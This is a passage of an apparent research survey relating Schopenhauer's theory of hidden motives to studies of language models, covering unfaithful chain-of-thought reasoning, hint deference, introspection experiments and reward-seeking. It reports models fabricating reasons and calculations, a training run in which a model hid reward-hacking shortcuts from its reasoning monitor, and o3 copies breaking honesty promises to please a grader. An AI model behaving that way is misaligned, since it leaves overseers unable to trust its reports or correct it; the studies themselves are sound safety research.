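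One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often wrote that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense, and wrongly answered no. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice that the standard had changed.

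This test is close to checking whether the errors of Schopenhauer's bookkeepers lean one way. Exactly half of the questions have yes as their right answer, so any lean towards yes or no will show in the errors. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to that whole type of question had to lean at least 5 points towards yes or no, and the question it answered less accurately had to be the one whose right answer went against that lean.

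They flagged 13.5 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were much lower for the reasoning models, at 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. Ambiguous questions may entirely explain the lowest rates, since about 2 per cent of the pairs were probably still ambiguous after filtering. Ambiguity cannot explain a rate of 13.5 per cent, however, and letting the models answer "N/A" reduced most rates only slightly.

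Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern implicit post hoc rationalisation, but they consider a rival explanation. Reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reason straightforwardly from those facts. In the median model, 52 per cent of the flagged pairs involved inconsistent facts alone, such as two release dates for the same film. In another 18 per cent, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which a change in recall cannot explain. Using probes, they also found that the lean was partly encoded before the reasoning began.

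They argue that even the inconsistent facts suggest motivated selection, because the model gets the date right in one version and wrong in the other. This is weak evidence, because they flagged only pairs in which the model did much better on one version, so many facts would be right once and wrong once whatever the reason. Faulty recall could still explain that half of the pairs.

The models' errors lean one way, as Schopenhauer said errors do, but his explanation does not apply, because a lean towards "no" in questions about rivers serves no interest. Learning to please users does not fully explain the lean either. Llama 3.1 70B, which was not trained as an assistant, had a higher rate (3.25 per cent) than the related Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which was (2.09 per cent).

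Some of the invented reasons seem to fill a gap in knowledge. With a small reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer at least once on 27.1 per cent of the questions, typically because it lacked information. With the largest budget, that share fell to 6.5 per cent, and on some questions the model now made up grounds for a yes or a no. A larger budget also slightly raised the share of flagged pairs.

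Arcuschin and colleagues also found that a model can describe work that its written reasoning does not contain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, was asked for which whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. It tried one example with n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. Its final answer, n = 1, was right. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step clearly invalid, so it could recognise the flaw, but this does not show that it did so while writing.

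Hint experiments look for one known cue, but a chain of thought can also omit causes that nobody thought to vary. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) searches for such causes by changing questions in many ways. It reports cases in which the reasoning gives no false cause, but a reader could not have predicted the model's behaviour from it. The paper presents these cases as examples and does not report how often they occur.

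### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A changed answer shows that a hint had an effect, but not how. The hint might have biased how the model weighed real considerations, as position did when the shoppers compared stockings, or the model might have started from the hinted answer and built the reasoning to reach it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a single case in which the model did the second.

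"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs break a model's activations into features, components that each tend to respond to something recognisable, and estimate which features influence which others. In one example, the model was given a calculation that included taking the cosine of 23423 and multiplying by 5. It cannot directly compute that cosine. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

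In its written solution, the model gave a value for the cosine and then multiplied it by 5 to get the answer. The graph showed that the model had derived the cosine from the suggested answer, 4. Features for 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for 4 ÷ 5, which produced the 0.8 that the model wrote as the cosine.

The researchers then suppressed these features one group at a time, and the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning reliably ended at the new one. They ran the same check on a problem the model could solve, the square root of 0.64. The model computed the root of 64 and always reached the right result whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

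This comes closer than any other experiment on hints to showing rationalisation as it happens. It traces the false reason to its source, whereas the paired design can only show that some cause is missing from the text. However, the researchers built the prompt and had a good idea of what they would find. Their method also doesn't show why the model attended to the user's answer. In another example, without a suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers concluded that it was guessing, though they could not rule out a computation that their method missed. Being unable to do the sum therefore seems enough to make the model give a false account, even when the user hasn't suggested an answer.

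### How training shapes what a model mentions

Training can affect which way a model's reasoning leans. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models keep to a source text when it conflicts with leanings they acquired in alignment training, which is meant to make them behave acceptably. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct kept to opposing sources 69.6 per cent of the time when it answered directly, but only 54.3 per cent when it reasoned first. The gap between opposing and agreeable sources grew from 26.1 to 40.7 percentage points. This is a fuller case of distortion by inclination than a lean towards "no", because the errors favour a particular kind of content and reasoning makes them more frequent. In smaller or less aligned models, reasoning instead led to hedging and open disclaimers.

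The paper also classified the reasoning behind such departures, and put 65.1 per cent of Claude's chains of thought in a category called rationalised override, in which the model assesses whether the content is safe instead of doing the task. But if the model departed from the source because of a concern for safety, the stated reason is the real one, even if the result is unwelcome. GPT-4o typically failed by overriding the source without comment, which is closer to what Schopenhauer had in mind.

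Training can also stop a model from mentioning a cause of its behaviour without removing the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting the way the task is marked, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the details. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

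Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61 per cent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and their number rose in line with the signs, to 126, then the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46 and the mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, apparently in fewer words, but the whole increase was in shortcuts it didn't mention.

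In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence about them in the other run. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing Schopenhauer's explanation that people overlook motives that would shame them. The model also left out what counted against it, but this doesn't require shame or a good opinion of itself to protect. Reasoning that admitted to a shortcut earned a lower score, so training made it rarer. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

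### The hint as a motive

In Schopenhauer's terms the hint is a motive, and the candidate for will is the model's tendency to defer to it. The terms fit the experiments in one respect, which is that the hint alone does not account for the answer. A hint that changes Gemma's answer may not change Qwen's, just as a dropped wallet tempts one passer-by and not another. Anthropic's researchers could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer at all, and the reason it did so would correspond to the will.

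But deference is an odd kind of will, because it isn't attached to a particular answer. A model that follows a hint to B will often follow another to C, whereas the heir who secretly wished a relative dead wanted a particular outcome. If the model favours any outcome here, it is agreement with whatever the prompt marks as correct, and in these experiments that is hard to distinguish from trying to get the answer right.

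As in the story about the scruple, the stated reasons were not enough to determine the answer, but they may still have been necessary. Mirtaheri and Belkin hinted at every option in turn, so their data could show whether the reasons mattered for each question. If a model that first answered A switches to B, C or D whenever the hint names it, the merits of B had nothing to do with its choice of B. If it switches only to B, those merits probably helped. Mirtaheri and Belkin report the categories by hint, benchmark and model, not by question, so this remains open.

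A more innocent reading is that the hint is evidence, and a good reasoner ought to use it. Say a model gives option A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, and C and D 0.1 each (the figures are invented). An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options, says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B becomes

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2/3) ≈ 0.84

and the model should switch. If it had begun 97 per cent sure of A, with 1 per cent on each of the others, B would rise only to about 0.11 and the model should stay with A. A model that treats hints as evidence will therefore give way where it is unsure and resist where it can work out the answer. That would explain why hints did least on algebra. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise found unfaithful reasoning more often on questions where the model's initial belief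 was weak. Where the belief was strong, the answer tended to be the same with or without written reasoning. Answers settled early and reasons that mislead thus tend to turn up on different questions.

This reading justifies the model's change of answer, but the stated reasoning still leaves out what prompted it. In the same way, someone who changed their answer because an expert disagreed, and then argued for the new one purely on its merits, would be giving an incomplete account of a sensible decision.

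The model may leave out the hint simply because nobody taught it to mention hints. The prompts asked it to think step by step about a question, and people who write solutions to such questions argue from the subject matter and don't usually list everything that influenced them. To tell this convention from concealment, one could compare how often models mention an expert's opinion, which anyone may cite, with how often they mention a leaked answer key, which they arguably should not have used. The comparison should include only answers that the hints changed. If models are concealing their use of hints, they should leave out the answer key more often, whereas a mere convention gives no reason to expect a difference.

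Models can learn to mention such cues. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a later training method by Turpin and colleagues that cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88 to 6 per cent. The habit of leaving cues out is evidently not deeply ingrained. But a model could achieve that result by mentioning every cue it reads, whether or not the cue changed its answer.

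## Whether a model can report what moves it

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by a different method from the one it describes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model runs two computations in parallel when it adds 36 and 59. One makes a rough estimate, near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

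Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without that guide. So nothing forced its explanation to match its method. The explanation is a rationalisation, but it is hard to see a wish behind it, since carrying the 1 is no more flattering than what the model really does. The error resembles that of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings by quality, because in both cases the explanation is the one anybody would have guessed.

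Schopenhauer's fourth claim is that people learn what they want only by observing themselves. It doesn't cover how they work things out. Most people can't describe how their brains add, either, and nobody concludes from this that they don't know what they want. To test the claim on a model, researchers have to ask it about something it favours and know the right answer from another source.

### Accurate reports and grounded reports

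A self-report can be accurate by luck or by rote. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, which it may have learned to say in training. A self-report is grounded if the state it describes causes it, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

Schopenhauer's claim is compatible with grounded self-knowledge. The man who learns from a rush of joy that he wanted his plan to go ahead has a grounded belief, since the want caused the joy and the joy caused the belief. The claim conflicts with what philosophers call privileged access, a stronger condition that requires a way of knowing one's own state that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which people notice without watching themselves eat. For a model, the test is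 whether its reports about its own preferences are more accurate than the guesses of an outsider who has the same text.

One apparent success has already failed this comparison. Sampling temperature controls how much randomness the software uses in picking each word. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. In the experiments of *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), however, models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and no better than chance. They seemed to base their answers on the kind of sentence. For example, a model asked for a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature.

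Temperature is an unfair test in one way. The software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model has no internal state of "high temperature" to report, and its only evidence is the words the software picked. A preference is a better test because it must exist somewhere in the model if it affects the model's choices.

### Preferences that appear only in choices

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that no outsider could have guessed. They made up 100 decision-makers, each choosing between things of one kind, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. Each option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without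 including the weights in the training text.

The researchers had each model make new choices and used these to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations that didn't include the earlier choices, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the training, the same models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result.

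Training the models on correct reports for half of the characters improved their reports for the other half, which then correlated at 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the best figure for people. Their reports of preferences that nobody had implanted also improved. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

The models could not have inferred their preferences by rereading their own choices, because the conversation contained none. But they had seen 50 of Macbeth's choices in training, and anyone who studied those could conclude that Macbeth likes low ceilings. A model might have learned this as a fact about Macbeth, separately from learning to choose as Macbeth does. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected, and acknowledge that the training may have instilled accurate reports as a side effect.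 To find out, researchers would have to examine the models' internal computations and see whether the choice and the report have a common source.

### A model that chooses well and reports badly

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They left the original models unchanged and trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to the layers. Each character chose whichever option had the higher utility:

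U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values the attribute can take, and pᵢ is the character's weight. One of the characters is Gregor Samsa, who chooses washing machines. Suppose noise runs from 40 to 80 decibels and price from $200 to $1,000, and Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and 50 for price, so he prefers quieter and more expensive machines. (The figures are invented, and the experiment used five attributes.) A machine that makes 50 decibels and costs $400 has a utility of −100 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.25 = −12.5. One that makes 70 decibels and costs $800 has a utility of −100 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.75 = −37.5, so Samsa chooses the quieter machine.

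There are then three lists of weights: the intended weights p, the weights p̂ that the researchers estimate from the model's choices, and the weights p̃ that the model reports. Atkinson and colleagues compare them with two correlations:

decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

faithfulness = corr(p̂, p̃)

Their "faithfulness" means only that the report matches the choices, and they treat grounding as a separate question.

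They saved copies of the 32-billion-parameter model, called checkpoints, during training. Between checkpoints 1,000 and 3,000, its decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92, and its faithfulness rose from about 0.25 to 0.83. The model was trained only on choices during that period, not on reports.

The early checkpoint fits Schopenhauer's picture closely. Something in the model quite dependably determines which washing machine it picks, but the model's account of it is mostly wrong. An observer who estimated the weights from a handful of choices could describe the model's preferences much more accurately than its own reports do. Vanity doesn't explain the errors, though, because there is nothing shameful about giving weight to how noisy a washing machine is.

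The later checkpoint fits the picture much less well, since the model's ignorance of Samsa's tastes ended without anyone training it to describe itself. A defender of Schopenhauer could reply that he expected people to discover their character over time from their actions, and that further training on choices is more of the same experience. On that view, the model has now inferred Samsa's tastes correctly from its choices, and it should have a record of them for use in reports, separate from whatever makes it choose.

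Neither checkpoint represents a stage that every model goes through. Qwen3 models of all five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but only the largest came to report its preferences accurately. Before being trained on random preferences, all but the smallest had reported their preferences with some accuracy, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. The training broke this agreement, and only the largest model regained it. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report the reverse of what they did. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation. In Google's Gemma 4, accurate reports appeared only in some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version, where they improved at the same time as the choices.

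The inaccuracy of the early reports also depended on how the researchers asked. They usually required an immediate answer. When they let the Qwen model reason first, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, although this was a single run. The model may have used its chain of thought to test which option it favoured. That would be close to Schopenhauer's account of self-knowledge, but the experiment doesn't establish how the reasoning helped.

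### Whether the choice and the report have a common source

Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another to see when the model's choices and reports stopped following the trained preferences. This happened five or six layers closer to the input in the later checkpoint than in the early one, so training seems to have moved the preferences to earlier layers. They suggest that the model already has machinery for putting things into words, and that this machinery can use only what earlier layers have made available.

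They tested the idea on the 14-billion-parameter model, which normally failed to report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, it reported them much better. When they trained only later layers, the faithfulness of its reports was around zero or negative. The model could learn to choose well either way, so whether it could describe a preference depended on which layers training had stored the preference in.

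To compare choosing with reporting directly, they trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with a new character for each pair. The two adapters in a pair had the same training data and starting values, but one was attached to the early checkpoint and the other to the late one. Both made good choices, but only the adapter on the late checkpoint gave accurate reports. The researchers then gradually turned each adapter up from off to on and estimated how much every part of it contributed to the choice and to the report, which gave two lists of scores. Attribution similarity is the cosine between these lists, the same measure that Cox and colleagues used to compare activations with their probe's direction.

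A score of 1 would mean that the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and a score near 0 that the two tasks have little in common. The average was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the accurate models, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 mattered most for reports but layer 49 mattered most for choices, so the preference had its main effect on choices 11 layers after reports took shape.

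The scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues checked them by switching parts of the adapters on and off. They turned off all but the parts that mattered most for one task, then tested the models on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This counts against the reply that the later checkpoint had merely finished observing its own behaviour. A separate record of Samsa's tastes would not need to share so much with whatever produces the choices. But the evidence shows sharing only on average, since the two groups' scores overlap and some accurate models had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues point out that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the preference they describe.

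The comparison also has a weakness, because all the accurate models used the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones used the early checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints could account for part of the gap. Atkinson and colleagues avoided this problem in one test that used only the early checkpoint. Its reports tended to be more accurate for characters with higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375. The method also relies on artificial preferences that a weighted sum describes exactly and on adapters rather than whole models, and the similarity test covered only one family of models. It is unknown whether the method would work for a preference acquired in ordinary training.

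### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another test for privileged access is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to questions without writing the answers out. They also trained other models on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for another model trained on the same facts. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4 against 21.7 per cent), though it had no further training in predicting itself.

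An obvious explanation is that the model internally computes the answer it would give and then reports the relevant feature of that answer. That would be a kind of privileged access, because the outsider can't run the same computation. But it is also very close to Schopenhauer's image of the intellect as a chemist waiting for a reaction. The model can produce a response and report it without any information about why it responds that way.

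*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection, that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model just because it resembles itself more. Models trained on different data differ in many ways. In the paper's tests, which asked models about their knowledge of grammar, similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage. The objection has less force against Binder and colleagues' finding that predictions followed a change in behaviour, since the model was nearly the same before and after the change.

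As an exception, Binder and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user suggests. They were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the outsider 76.5 per cent. Chains of thought often left out this same tendency in the experiments on hints.

### Concepts that researchers put into the activations

Lindsey tested access to something simpler than a preference. He first explains in the prompt that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one, then steers the model along the direction that represents a word such as "dust". An answer counts as a success only if it announces an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then names the right concept. Without the first condition, the model might just notice that it keeps writing about dust. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses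 a version of the prompt that adds that half the trials are controls.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable. Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, and Opus 4 did best among the Claude models Lindsey tried. Versions not yet trained as assistants had a success rate no higher than their false-alarm rate.

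Some of the failures look very much like Schopenhauer's cases. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed," so the concept shaped the same reply that denied detecting it. With "amphitheaters" injected in a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything, then used the word and corrected itself. It learned of the injected concept from what it had just written, like a person who learns from an action what they had wanted.

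In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, and asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations just before the word, the model accepted it as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model must have used its earlier activations to tell whether the word was its own. Most of the volunteers who received the wrong photograph failed at a similar task, though the model's task was easier because the word didn't fit.

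Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that success on such tests amounts to introspection. In Lindsey's trials, only an injection makes the model's state unusual, so a model that merely detected that something was unusual would do as well as one that monitored its own activations. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, despite instructions to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Lindsey's Claude models. Detecting that something is unusual is not enough to name the concept, but combined with a tendency to write "dust", it might produce the same answer.

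Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues computed the labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

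Even reports that depend on the activations may need very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. They used OLMo 3 32B, which has published copies from every stage of its training. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1 per cent). In the finished base model, the probe was correct 99.1 per cent of the time and the model 89.6 per cent.

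As in the washing machine experiment, an outsider with the right instrument can read the information well before the model can report it. But Rubin and colleagues also found a weaker trace of the alteration in a network with random weights. They conclude that the answer is readily accessible, and that finding it need not imply any wider ability to inspect oneself. The model's success also depended on where they made the change. When they altered layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy was 37.7 per cent. That fits the idea that a model can best report what enters early, though an artificial disturbance is very different from a preference.

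Barez and colleagues reviewed this debate and concluded that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. A single success at reporting a drive would show that the access at issue in Schopenhauer's claim is possible. None of the injection experiments provides one, because a concept injected into the activations is not a drive. The experiment on preferences is narrower but bears on the claim much more directly.

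### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

If a model can only repeat what it has learned about itself, its self-explanations should go out of date when its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Introspective Coupling*. They gave the model questions containing a hint and trained it to state how its answer would change if the hint were removed. They took the correct responses for this training from the model's earlier behaviour. The training altered that behaviour a little, so some of the explanations the model was learning from became false.

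On held-out questions where the old and new behaviours called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks. The figure was 82 per cent when the model judged whether someone in a story had behaved badly, a judgement that first- or third-person framing could affect. It was 63 per cent when the model decided whether to refuse a request, a decision that could depend on who the user claimed to be. The model was never shown an explanation based on its new behaviour, so it cannot have been repeating one.

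They also copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. Copies that changed the answer usually changed the explanation too (correlation 0.89). This suggests that the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations, as the accurate reports about washing machines appeared to.

The effect appeared only under a certain kind of training, which minimised

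error in the explanations + λ × departure from the original behaviour

With λ set to 0, the model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. The correlation between effects on answers and effects on explanations was also lower, at 0.527. Guo and colleagues think the training explanations have to stay mostly true of the model while it learns from them, although one of their experiments suggests that other factors matter too. Explanations from a different model sometimes worked as well, provided the two models behaved alike.

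They trained the model to predict the effect of a cue that the question points out, so the model doesn't have to find the cause itself or volunteer it. Still, the training covers the same hints that chains of thought tend to omit, and the trained model can often tell whether a hint affects it. When a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, the model may therefore lack access to the hint's effect, or it may have access that nothing in the prompt requires it to use. *Introspection Adapters*, by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, extends the same idea to whole habits. They implanted known behaviours, such as playing down medical problems, in copies of a model and used these copies to train an adapter that makes models describe what they have learned to do.

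A model's self-description can also match its behaviour because the behaviour changed to fit the description. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish training that fits a model's self-descriptions to its behaviour from training that does the reverse. If a model describes itself as cautious and training then makes it cautious, the description has come true but wasn't a report of anything, much like the preference for Greece that people invented and then acted on. You can't tell from a single check that the two agree which was fitted to the other. Guo and colleagues can tell, because in their experiment the behaviour changed first and the explanations followed.

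Schopenhauer thought the intellect's ignorance of the will was built into the mind. In language models, such ignorance varies with the model's size, the layer that holds the preference and the amount of training, and a model can show it at one checkpoint and largely lose it by another. But training gave these models no incentive to hide their preferences, because it rewarded neither silence about Samsa's washing machines nor a flattering account of them. The model in Google's accidental experiment learned to avoid mentioning shortcuts. A model that had similarly learned to avoid admitting a preference might have full access to that preference and still report something else.

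## Whether anything in a model plays the part of the will

Researchers invented the preference for quiet washing machines that Qwen3 acquired, and limited it to Gregor Samsa's purchases. Schopenhauer's fifth claim concerns something much broader, a single unchangeable drive behind all of a person's conduct. To play that part in a model, a disposition would have to last, affect the model's behaviour in very different situations, be active before the model reasons, and be missing from the reasons the model gives.

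The obvious candidates for the part of the will are the training objective, the various habits that training produces, a learned tendency to seek a high score, and the character that developers try to give the model.

### The objective and the habits it leaves

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods they use afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

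The training objective looks a little like Schopenhauer's will because it has no knowledge of its own, exists before the model can reason, and shapes everything the model learns. But it is a rule in the developer's software for changing the model, and it stops operating when training stops. Training a model on an objective need not make the model want that objective, just as breeding dogs for speed need not make them want to be fast.

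We also can't tell from the objective what a model has become disposed to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that selection acts only on what an agent does, whatever objectives its designers gave it.

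Training can also spread traits that nobody asked for. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks them with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form it is

ΔT = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here T is the share of outputs that have the trait, and s is 1 for an output that has it and 0 for one that doesn't. Training multiplies an output's frequency by w, and w̄ is the average of w. To take invented figures, suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and flattering answers happen to score better, so w is 1.5 for them and 1 for the rest. Then w̄ is 1.1, the covariance is 0.08, and the share of flattering answers rises by 0.07, to about 27 per cent. If no answer had been flattering to begin with, the covariance would have been zero and flattery could not have spread.

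Flattery spreads in this example without the model aiming at anything. Habits like this exist before the model starts to reason and last until further training removes them. The lean towards "no" and the deference to hints show that chains of thought often leave such habits out. But the habits mostly lack generality. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get models to cheat on coding problems through reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did so much more readily when fine-tuned.

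Nobody can yet reliably predict how far a habit learned in training will carry over to new situations. The field has no principled account of what reinforcement learning agents will pursue in unfamiliar environments, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 such environments.

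### Siding with the grader

A model in reinforcement learning can raise its score by doing the task well or by exploiting flaws in the marking. In the four games of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, each with a built-in loophole, models often learned to exploit the loophole without being told to. A model can learn this without representing the score, because an action that raises the score becomes more frequent, as flattery did in the example. Højmark and colleagues reserve the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

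As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like an obedient one. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and some other party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is the rate of some behaviour f, the measure is

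gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

and a large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described what each party liked but never how AI models behave, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The conflict between the parties is essential. In preliminary trials the documents gave only one party's wishes, and the models inferred that the other parties would probably want the same.

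They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one capabilities training run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to finish. A late copy broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when they had taught it the reverse. For an early copy the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two copies.

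Questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, gave a similar result. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later copies sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among those other parties changed comparatively little, so they had not just become more obedient to everyone the documents mentioned.

The experiment fits Schopenhauer's view that knowledge redirects conduct without changing the underlying want. The documents change what the model believes about the grader, and its conduct changes accordingly, but its tendency to side with the grader remains. Højmark and colleagues worry that correcting a reward-seeker in training may only update its beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings, leaving its underlying preference intact. But the model's tendency to side with the grader developed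 during the training run, whereas Schopenhauer held that character is innate.

It is also less hidden than Schopenhauer's will. In the promise task, the choice was often explicit in the model's chain of thought. On tests for reward-seeking, two copies of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and acted to suit it in 39 to 42 per cent, so in some cases the grader may have mattered without being mentioned. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 4.8. In around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads activations found signs of awareness of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

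They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of task, not as a global trait. A model might attend to graders when writing code but not in ordinary chat. Even on code, not every model shows the tendency. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and could not replicate the effect. This doesn't overturn the finding about o3, since the two models differ in many ways, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce the tendency.

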